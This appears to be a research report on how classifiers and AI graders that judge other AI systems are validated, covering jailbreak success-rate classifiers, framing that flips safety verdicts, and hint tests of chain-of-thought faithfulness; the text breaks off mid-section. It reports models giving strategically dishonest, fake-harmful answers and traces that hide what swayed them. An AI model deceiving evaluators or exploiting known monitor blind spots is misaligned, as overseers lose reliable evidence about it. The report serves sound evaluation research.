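# Assuring the machine learning tools that produce safety evidence about other AI systems

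## What it means to use one AI system as evidence about another

Assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For AI systems, much of that evidence now comes from other AI systems. One model answers questions, writes code or talks with users. A second model reviews the outputs and marks the harmful ones, and a company, regulator or researcher then cites how many it marked.

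Evaluators use AI systems to assess other AI systems mainly because there is too much material for people to review. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for schools, handles millions of messages from teachers and students every month. At one minute per message, a person would need more than eight working years to read one million. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such evaluations, also attributes the practice to a scale that human assessors cannot match. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that language models are now the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, yet researchers rarely test these models beyond checking that they agree with people on simple, static benchmarks.

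Developers put a good deal of weight on the results of using one AI system to test another. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on an automated behavioral audit ("aligned" means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers intend). An unofficial summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote. An investigator model plays out the scenarios with the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

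In this report, a *learned tool* is a trained model that produces evidence about another system. That other system is the *evaluated system*, and evidence that consists of the tool's output is *learned evidence*.

### Three kinds of learned tool

A *harm classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into harmful and harmless. It usually returns a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. An *AI grader*, which researchers often call an LLM judge, is a general language model prompted with what to look for and how to score it. It needs no training for the job, so a team can set one up in an afternoon and change its verdicts just as quickly by rewording the prompt. The two categories overlap, since some developers train a general model further for grading.

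An algorithm builds a *learned causal model* by inferring from records of a system's operation which factors cause which others. If an automated car misses more pedestrians in the rain, the rain may cause the misses, or it may merely coincide with darkness, which causes them. Engineers have long drawn causal diagrams by hand for such questions. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, draws one that runs from causes such as limited training data, through weaknesses in the trained model, to unsafe actions. A colleague who doubts an arrow in that diagram can ask Burton to justify it, whereas the arrows in a learned causal model come from the data and the algorithm's assumptions.

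All three depend on their *configuration*, which is the model, prompt or rubric, threshold, and algorithm settings that people choose before the tool runs.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Safety engineers use evidence to support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers and healthcare later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

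*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: that the system would not give real help to people who carry out conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards off, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The argument is the reasoning that links the levels, in this case that conventional and new attacks cover the ways the system could add to cyber risk. The lowest level is the evidence, such as the results of tests in which the system attempts attack tasks.

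When an AI grader reads the test transcripts and finds nothing dangerous, the safety argument needs one more step, which is that the grader would have noticed anything dangerous that was there. Such steps are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published cyber template because its claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They also object that AI safety cases tend to argue from what testers failed to find at deployment, whereas an aircraft maker would point to design decisions made throughout development. If they are right, the quality of the search matters even more for AI than for aircraft, and developers have handed that search to learned tools.

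### The four outcomes of a yes/no test

A tool that marks each transcript as harmful or harmless can flag a harmful transcript (a true positive), pass a harmless one (a true negative), flag a harmless one (a false positive), or pass a harmful one (a false negative). The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful transcripts that the tool misses, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags.

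Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, and that the tool has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct. The tool's *precision*, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, is therefore about 15%, which surprises most people who have just heard the two error rates. The harmless transcripts outnumber the harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small percentage of them swamps nearly all of the rest. With $p$ for the share of transcripts that are truly harmful:

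$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

If half the transcripts were harmful, the same tool with the same error rates would have a precision of 95%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where harm is rare.

MagicSchool's graders check for failures of student safety, tone, teaching value and output structure. At one stage, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. Russell's team raised that to 49% by running each grader several times and requiring a unanimous verdict, choosing the underlying model separately for each grader, and softening the rubrics. Changes like these could easily make a grader miss more, so the team tested the graders on a synthetic set of egregious failures, and all 21 still caught every failure. That is reassuring about blatant cases, but it doesn't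 establish the false-negative rate on subtle ones.

The raw count is also misleading, because reporting all 585 flags as harmful transcripts would put the harm rate at nearly 6%, when it is actually 1%. Good estimates of both error rates make it possible to work back to the true figure, as *Noisy but Valid* does. The ten misses are harder to deal with. If they are scattered at random, the tool just misses some harm overall. If all ten are in a language the tool handles badly, it may be unable to detect harm in that language, and the average miss rate of 10% would not show this.

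Overall accuracy is an even worse summary. The tool in the table gives the right verdict on 95% of transcripts, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 99%. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The tool in the table gets about 0.25, and the one that never flags gets 0. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small language model graded 54 items that the paper's author had already labelled. For most families of items, its agreement with the author was at or near the level a judge would reach by always giving the most common answer. The paper rightly treats this as a reason to validate graders before using them.

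The tolerable rate of each error depends on the use. For cancer screening from X-rays, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that safety requirements include acceptable true-positive and false-positive rates, taking into account how well human experts perform and how closely a clinician checks the output.

### The regress

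The example simply assumed the two error rates. In practice somebody has to measure them:

1. A developer claims that its system rarely produces harmful answers. The claim rests on a learned tool's count.
2. The count is only as good as the tool, so the developer points to a validation study, which compares the tool's verdicts with *reference labels*, the answers that the study takes as correct.
3. The labels come from somewhere. If people wrote them, the chain ends with those people. If another learned tool produced them, that tool needs a validation study of its own, and step 2 starts again.

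*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) contains such a chain. The paper presents a method for making language models safer, and one resulting model, SafeMoE-XL, scores 90.8% on safety as graded by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. To support GPT-4o's grading, the researchers compared its safe/unsafe verdicts on 500 samples with those of three other learned tools. It agreed with GPT-5 on 90.9%, Claude Opus on 92.1%, and Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier, on 84.1%. Human raters then labelled 152 samples. GPT-4o matched 98.2% of the safe labels and was stricter than the raters about what counted as unsafe.

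Those 152 human labels are stronger evidence than the 1,500 machine comparisons. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus are all large language models, and their training data probably overlaps a great deal, so they may well get the same cases wrong. When several tools have a *shared blind spot*, their agreement adds little evidence. The lower agreement with Llama Guard 3 could mean that it is a weaker tool or a more independent one, and we cannot tell which from the percentages. Even graders that agree closely are not interchangeable, since SafeMoE-XL's safety score rises to 95.3% when Claude Opus is the grader.

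### Where the chain can stop

Checks on these tools usually end with human labels. Those labels are slow and expensive to collect, which is why the tools took over the work, so the labelled samples tend to be small. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and labels from a single person, as in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, can't show how much. Sometimes the labels arrive after the tool is released. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a grader for the psychological safety of chatbots, was released while its validation study with several human raters was still forthcoming, and its developers call its readings "directional" until then.

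Some checks involve no learning. If a model writes a program, a tester can run it and compare the output with the right answer. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker, which is an ordinary program, can verify every step. These checks are the firmest available place to end a chain of evidence, though somebody still has to choose the tests and state the theorem, and a program can pass a weak test. More importantly, most questions about harm cannot be checked this way, including whether a conversation is manipulative. Burton notes that even for cars, nobody can in practice prove that a machine learning system meets its safety guarantees on every possible input, so engineers have to infer it from samples.

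The chain of evidence can also end in later outcomes. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to trust in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty, and the past is a fair guide to the future, listeners can put 95% confidence in the next such prediction. This works for common, visible failures, but there is no record for a harm that has never happened, and a catastrophic harm has to be prevented before there is a record of it.

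### The same problem in older instruments

The sociologist Harry Collins named this regress in physics the "experimenter's regress" in his book *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples that Einstein's theory predicts, with a large aluminium bar. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber faulted all six, and his own critics faulted five of them, according to Feiten's slides on the book, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. Physicists needed a good detector to learn whether the waves reach Earth, but to know that a detector was good, they had to see it give the correct result, which depended on whether the waves reach Earth. Some critics tried to calibrate the bars by feeding electrostatic pulses into them and measuring how well each detector picked them up. Collins replies that this need not have settled anything,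 because one can dispute whether a pulse mimics a gravitational wave. (One can likewise dispute whether synthetic egregious failures mimic real ones.) In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) holds that it took a determined effort by certain scientists to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent, on top of the negative results, to finish Weber's claims. The physicist Allan Franklin disagrees, and in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (1999) he treats Collins's view as scepticism about experimental evidence. Franklin's remedy for a similar circle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, is to check an instrument against another that works on a different principle, such as a mercury thermometer against a gas one, but two large language models are much more alike than those two thermometers.

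Measuring temperature once posed a similar circular problem, which the philosopher Hasok Chang traced in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To show that mercury expands evenly as it warms, a researcher would have to plot its volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer the researcher already trusts. Lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, give Chang's figures for thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but differed in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. In an interview for The HPS Podcast, *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang says that people started from a standard they knew to be shaky and used it to build a better one. They first accepted simple liquid-in-glass devices because these agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and later trusted the devices over the feeling. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor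 Regnault added a test that needed no theory of heat, which was that instruments of the same type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings at high temperatures varied with the type of glass, by more than six degrees in one comparison. Air thermometers passed, agreeing to within about 0.3 degrees. But Chang points out that two types of thermometer could each pass this test and still disagree with each other. An AI grader that returns the same wrong verdict on every run would also pass.

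## Classifiers that count successful attacks on chatbots

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and other harmful things. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to get an answer anyway. Researchers measure how well jailbreaks work by the *attack success rate*, the percentage of attempts in which the chatbot does what it should have refused to do. They cite a high rate to show that a new jailbreak is strong, or a low one to show that a defended model is robust. They usually use a harm classifier or an AI grader to judge which attempts succeeded.

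### From a harmful request to a percentage

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, gave researchers a standard way to produce the rate, along with 510 harmful requests to use in it. The procedure has three steps:

1. An attack method turns a harmful request $y$ into test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$.
2. The chatbot $f$ answers each input.
3. A classifier $c$ reads each answer next to the original request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

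The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the verdicts:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

False positives raise the measured attack success rate and misses lower it. The classifier's threshold also affects the rate, as do other settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answers could change the rate by up to 30% under an older counting method, which searched answers for stock refusal phrases. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, find problems at every stage of evaluation, from the choice of requests to the final grading.

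Many studies also allow repeated attempts at each request, and count the request as a success if the classifier flags any of the answers. Thousands of attempts therefore create thousands of chances for a false positive.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the chatbot clearly tries to write the malware, even if the code doesn't run, because they want to measure its refusals separately from its skill. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask whether the answer would be useful to an attacker. Both definitions are reasonable, but some answers count as successes under only one of them.

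### The validations of 2024

Souly and colleagues had good reason to ask whether answers were useful. One published jailbreak had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and the example given was a cut-off answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found nothing usable about explosives. They also found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make chatbots less capable, so chatbots that complied often gave poor answers.

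Their AI grader, StrongREJECT, first decides whether the chatbot refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

To validate it, they hired five people to rate 1,361 answers and used each answer's median rating as its reference label. The table compares four tools' scores with those labels. Bias is the average amount by which a tool scored too high, and error is the average size of its mistakes in either direction. The last column gives the correlation between the tool's ranking of jailbreak methods and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

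| Tool | Bias | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The phrase search performed very poorly, and the other three did well. Mazeika and colleagues had similarly found that their classifier, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained for the task, agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time.

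The fine-tuned StrongREJECT is a small model that researchers can run on their own hardware. Souly and colleagues trained it on about 15,000 answers that the prompted version had graded using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The training grades therefore came from another model, and the researchers used human labels only to check the result.

### The Coin Flip audit

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) that classifiers of this kind did little better than chance on the output of real attacks. They attributed this to *distribution shift*, a difference between the data people check a tool on and the data they use it on.

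The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and tested them on four open models, ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They used five attacks. The simplest is to make the request directly, and three others search automatically for an input that works. The fifth, Best-of-N, tries each request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer that looks most harmful.

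The fine-tuned StrongREJECT then scored every answer, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. The scale ran from 1 for a plain refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and found 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful. They compared the labels with those of four classifiers: HarmBench's, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge.

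The paper's statistics conflict in places. It gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one, but the two batches add up to 6,642. More seriously, it reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are almost certainly right and the percentages swapped. The paper also states that the number of answers falls with each step up the harm scale, so the top three of the five levels can't hold more than 60% of the answers, and 78% can't be the harmful share. So when StrongREJECT flagged an answer in this study, it was right only about 22% of the time.

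For the main comparison, the researchers balanced the sample so that half the answers from each pairing of model and attack were harmful. Random guessing would therefore be 50% accurate. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

Schwinn and colleagues distinguish three shifts. *Attack shift* arises because an attack can garble a chatbot's answers, so they look unlike the harmful texts the classifier was trained on. *Model shift* arises because each chatbot has its own writing style. *Data shift* comes from the subject matter, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. These effects combine unpredictably. The same attack can produce output that is hard to grade on one model and easier on another, so a classifier's error rate cannot be measured once and applied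 everywhere.

Poor accuracy could also come from a badly placed threshold, which would be easy to fix. To test for this, the researchers computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Its scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones, so moving the threshold would not have made it accurate.

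### Best-of-N and the value of a second flag

These errors can change which attack looks strongest. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate by the usual count, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the classifier's precision on that attack's answers. Many of its counted successes were harmless answers that the classifier had wrongly flagged. This can happen even if the attack doesn't target the classifier, because with enough tries it will produce a harmless answer that the classifier flags.

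Multiplying by precision is a rough correction. It takes no account of harmful answers that the classifier missed, and it treats each success as if it rested on a single flagged answer. An attack may well produce several flagged answers to the same request, and only one of them has to be truly harmful. If each flag is correct with probability $\pi$ (the precision), and the errors are independent, then the chance that at least one of $k$ flagged answers is harmful is

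$$1-(1-\pi)^k$$

because $(1-\pi)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ flags are wrong.

| Precision | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 22% | 39% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |

At 22% precision, one flag is poor evidence that the attack succeeded, but ten flags look like strong evidence. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

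Assuming independence is generous, though, because ten answers to the same request from the same chatbot will often resemble one another, and if the classifier misreads one, it may misread them all. Suppose that 44% of the flags are correct on half the requests, and none are correct on the other half. Average precision is still 22%, but the chance that ten flags on a randomly chosen request include a harmful answer drops from 92% to about 50%. If the flags on each request were either all correct or all wrong, the chance would stay at 22% however many flags the attack collected. Any variation in precision between requests makes the true chance lower than the formula gives, and the audit found that accuracy varied a great deal between requests.

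Best-of-N's fall to last place is therefore less certain than its loss of first place. An attack with ten flags per request deserves more credit than plain multiplication gives it. How much more depends on how strongly the errors cluster, which takes human labels to find out. (A later section covers better ways to correct a grader's count.)

### When several classifiers agree

A natural remedy is to ask several classifiers and trust them when they agree. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a score based on entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of votes is. If a fraction $p$ of the classifiers flag an answer, the score is

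$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four classifiers, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one vote about 0.19 and an even split 0. High agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, because on several requests the classifiers were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

The researchers also measured each classifier's accuracy on the answers that all the others had misjudged. If the classifiers made independent errors, each should have done about as well as usual. Three of them had overall accuracies between 0.51 and 0.59 but scored only between 0.17 and 0.30 on these answers, so they were usually wrong when all the others were. This may be partly because the classifiers share a tendency to flag anything that isn't a refusal, but that explanation doesn't make the panel more reliable. Voting also helps little when classifiers are this weak. Three fully independent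 classifiers with 55% accuracy would reach only 57% by majority vote.

Benchmarks still use agreement between classifiers as a check. *SSP-Bench* (2026) grades chatbots with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and regrades the same answers with Meta's Llama Guard 4. The two put the chatbots in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.968. That is decent evidence that the order doesn't hinge on the choice of classifier. It can't rule out a shared blind spot, and two tools can rank chatbots identically while both get the actual rates wrong. (What this does to a safety argument comes up in a later section.)

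Schwinn and colleagues offer two datasets in response. JudgeStressTest, which is for testing new classifiers, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four classifiers graded correctly. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose answers the classifiers graded most accurately. This raises average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers measured it on the same data they used to choose the requests. ReliableBench also doesn't measure how chatbots respond to the requests that were harder to grade, since it drops them.

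### How far the audit reaches

People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, because most attempts end in a refusal and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. They never saw the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit can show that flags are often wrong but provides very little evidence of how many harmful answers go uncounted.

The filter also made the sample unusually hard. One learned tool had already misclassified every harmless answer in it, and other tools built for the same job may well make the same mistakes. If a classifier recognises all 900 plain refusals in a set of 1,000 answers and gets 55 of the other 100 right, its accuracy is 95.5% on the full set and 55% on the difficult part. An evaluator could honestly report either number, but the second is more relevant to an attack success rate, which depends largely on the doubtful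 answers.

Two later tests used samples that nobody had filtered in this way. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran the HarmBench classifier and three small open chat models on 596 answers, each with labels from three people. The chat models acted as AI graders with a short prompt. Gao reports precision and miss rates, and from these one can work out the success rate that each tool would have announced for the same answers:

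| Tool | Precision | False-negative rate | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 3% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 83% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 94% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering its figure from 53% to 44%. It makes the Qwen graders' counts worse, because they were already far too low. The Qwen graders are very small models, and Gao did not tune the prompt, so these figures don't show how well a strong grader would perform. They do show that a grader can be right nearly every time it flags a successful attack and still miss too many to be useful for counting them.

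*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six tools on two sets of human-labelled answers. Mu used the same recent 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for every method that needed a general language model. On the first set of 400 answers, which includes refusals, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate and the prompted StrongREJECT 89.5%. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the chatbot answered each, was the most accurate at 92.3%.

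Mu's second set leaves out refusals, and only 73 of its 330 answers (22%) count as successful attacks, the same share as in the Coin Flip sample. StrongREJECT still reached 93% accuracy on it and JADES 95.2%, while calling every attack a failure would have scored 78%. So the absence of refusals can't by itself explain the audit's poor results.

A stronger grader may explain some of the gap for StrongREJECT, since Mu ran the prompted version on a much larger model than the fine-tuned scorer. But all three studies used the same HarmBench classifier, which was about 90% accurate in Gao's test and 88% in Mu's first set, yet close to chance in the audit. That difference must come from the answers or the labels, and the most likely causes are the StrongREJECT filter and the attacks that made thousands of tries. Mu points out that each of the study's own data sets comes from a team that also built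 one of the six tools, so the tool and the labels may share assumptions about what a successful jailbreak is.

Some graders with high accuracy also raised many false alarms. On Mu's second set, the grader from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier work, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its grader. The grader agreed with a human reader on over 95% of 855 answers, but only 83 of the answers were harmful, and 35 of the grader's 114 flags were false.

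The audit did not include a frontier AI grader, meaning one of the most capable general models, so its conclusions shouldn't be extended to such graders. Some evidence on newer graders is encouraging. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade answers from five chatbots, and a person labelled 185 of those answers without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed closely on whether an answer gave usable harmful content, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. However, this check relied on one person and a small sample, and it did not include the kind of attack on which the older classifiers did worst.

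### Apologies, framing and answers that only sound harmful

Chatbots usually apologize when they refuse, so a machine learning tool can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 AI graders by showing them an answer beside a copy that opened with an apology. The two were otherwise identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. Most of the graders called the apologetic copy safer, by a margin of up to 98%.

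That number is widely cited, but it comes from an artificial comparison in which nothing else separated the two answers, so even a slight preference could decide almost every verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test in which the graders compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's answers then shifted its win rate by at most about 15 points, which is still enough to reverse a close result. Panels of graders reduced the problem but did not remove it, and graders that agreed better with people were not reliably harder to sway.

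The effect also appears when a tool grades one answer at a time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes in the style of an answer could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short framing texts to 600 answers, without changing the answers, and counted how often a correct verdict flipped. The worst rate was 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.3% for Llama Guard 4, while the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's rate was still 18.2% when the researchers took the majority of three verdicts.

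The largest of these effects came from framing that also made a new claim. Text that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of verdicts on the two weakest tools, a small share but more than their ordinary inconsistency from run to run. A shorter grading prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and look only for usable harmful content, cut its 19.9% to 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues did not test frontier graders, but newer models can still be sensitive to the prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that just rewording the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved measured harm rates by up to 24.2 points.

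A reassuring tone makes a classifier miss harmful responses, which lowers the measured attack success rate. False positives, like those in Best-of-N, raise it. A reader who doesn't know which error is more common in a study can't tell whether the published rate is too high or too low.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or useless. More capable models were better at this, and the tendency varied unpredictably even within a model family. A classifier that flags such an answer counts a successful attack, even though the attacker got nothing useful.

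Human labels don't necessarily settle these cases. The labellers in the Coin Flip audit judged whether the chatbot was complying and were told to disregard whether its instructions would work, so they too would count a convincing fake as harmful. Under StrongREJECT's definition, the fake should count as a failed attack, but only a reader with the relevant expertise could spot the flaw. Panfilov and colleagues detected the fakes with probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its text. A probe is also a learned tool, and checking it requires a set of answers already known to be fake.

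## Three classifiers applied to the same reasoning traces

The tools in the previous section grade a chatbot's answers. Others grade the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, known as its *chain of thought* or *reasoning trace*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading these traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they warn that some misbehaviour will slip through. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is now typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI treats monitorability, roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, as "a core pillar" of its safety cases, and writes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that it has relied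 partly on chains of thought. Both organisations also see signs that models are becoming harder to monitor, and tracking that change requires a measure that means the same thing from one study to the next.

A trace is most useful if it mentions what actually drove the model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, mistakes the cyclist for a sign and then reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the report will look for the fault in the wrong place. Of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, they count 217 whose central claims need the written reasoning to be a true account of the model's computation. In 31 of those, the researchers rely on it for safety or deployment. (GPT-4o sorted the papers, so this count is itself learned evidence.)

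### The hint test

Researchers usually can't see what drove a model's answer, so they plant a cause and check whether the trace mentions it:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher asks the question again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher infers that the hint swayed it.
4. A classifier reads the trace from the second run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

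The *faithfulness rate* is the share of swayed traces that the classifier accepts in step 4. Barez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and five hints. One hint cites a Stanford professor who favours the answer. Another tells the model that it chose this answer in an earlier conversation. The other three present the answer as part of the question's metadata, as what the automatic grading system expects, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of roughly 30,000 hinted runs.

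Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, then applied three classifiers to those same 10,276 traces.

| Classifier | How it decides | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | Searches for phrases such as "professor suggests" or "string match" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Accepts every pattern match, and sends the other traces to a panel of three models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash) for a majority vote | 82.6% |
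| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reads every trace and judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The paper's figures for the pattern matcher are inconsistent. It reports an overall rate of 74.4%, but its rates for each hint, weighted by the number of traces, average about 82%. Depending on which figures are right, the panel raised the rate by eight points or by less than one. The figures for the pipeline and for Claude Sonnet 4 ("Sonnet" from here on) are consistent, so the comparison below uses only those two.

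### Results by hint and by model

| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| The metadata contains the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The grading system expects the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

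Models acknowledge the professor hint more often than any other according to the pipeline's verdicts, but less often than any except the earlier-answer hint according to Sonnet's. Young concludes in the companion paper, based on Sonnet's verdicts, that models are least open about social pressure (the professor and earlier-answer hints) and most open about hints that involve breaking rules. The pipeline's verdicts contradict this conclusion for the professor hint.

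For the grading-system hint, the two classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 traces (19%), although their overall acceptance rates differed by only 2.9 points. The pipeline alone accepted 313 and Sonnet alone accepted 230, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

Model rankings also change with the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the pipeline's verdicts, with 98.9%, and seventh by Sonnet's, with 68.3%. Its fall comes largely from the professor hint, where Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of its traces. A developer looking for a model with trustworthy reasoning could therefore choose Qwen based on one classifier and reject it based on the other. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is in the top two on both lists and Seed-1.6-Flash is last on both. The rank correlation is 0.67, but with only 12 models its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16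 to 0.90. The companion paper describes the relative rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. The 20-point gap between Young's figures comes entirely from the classifiers, because the traces are identical. The difference from Anthropic's 39% could also come from the hints, which Young worded more explicitly, or from a different version of the model.

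### Working out kappa for the professor hint

The two classifiers' verdicts on the 2,034 professor traces were:

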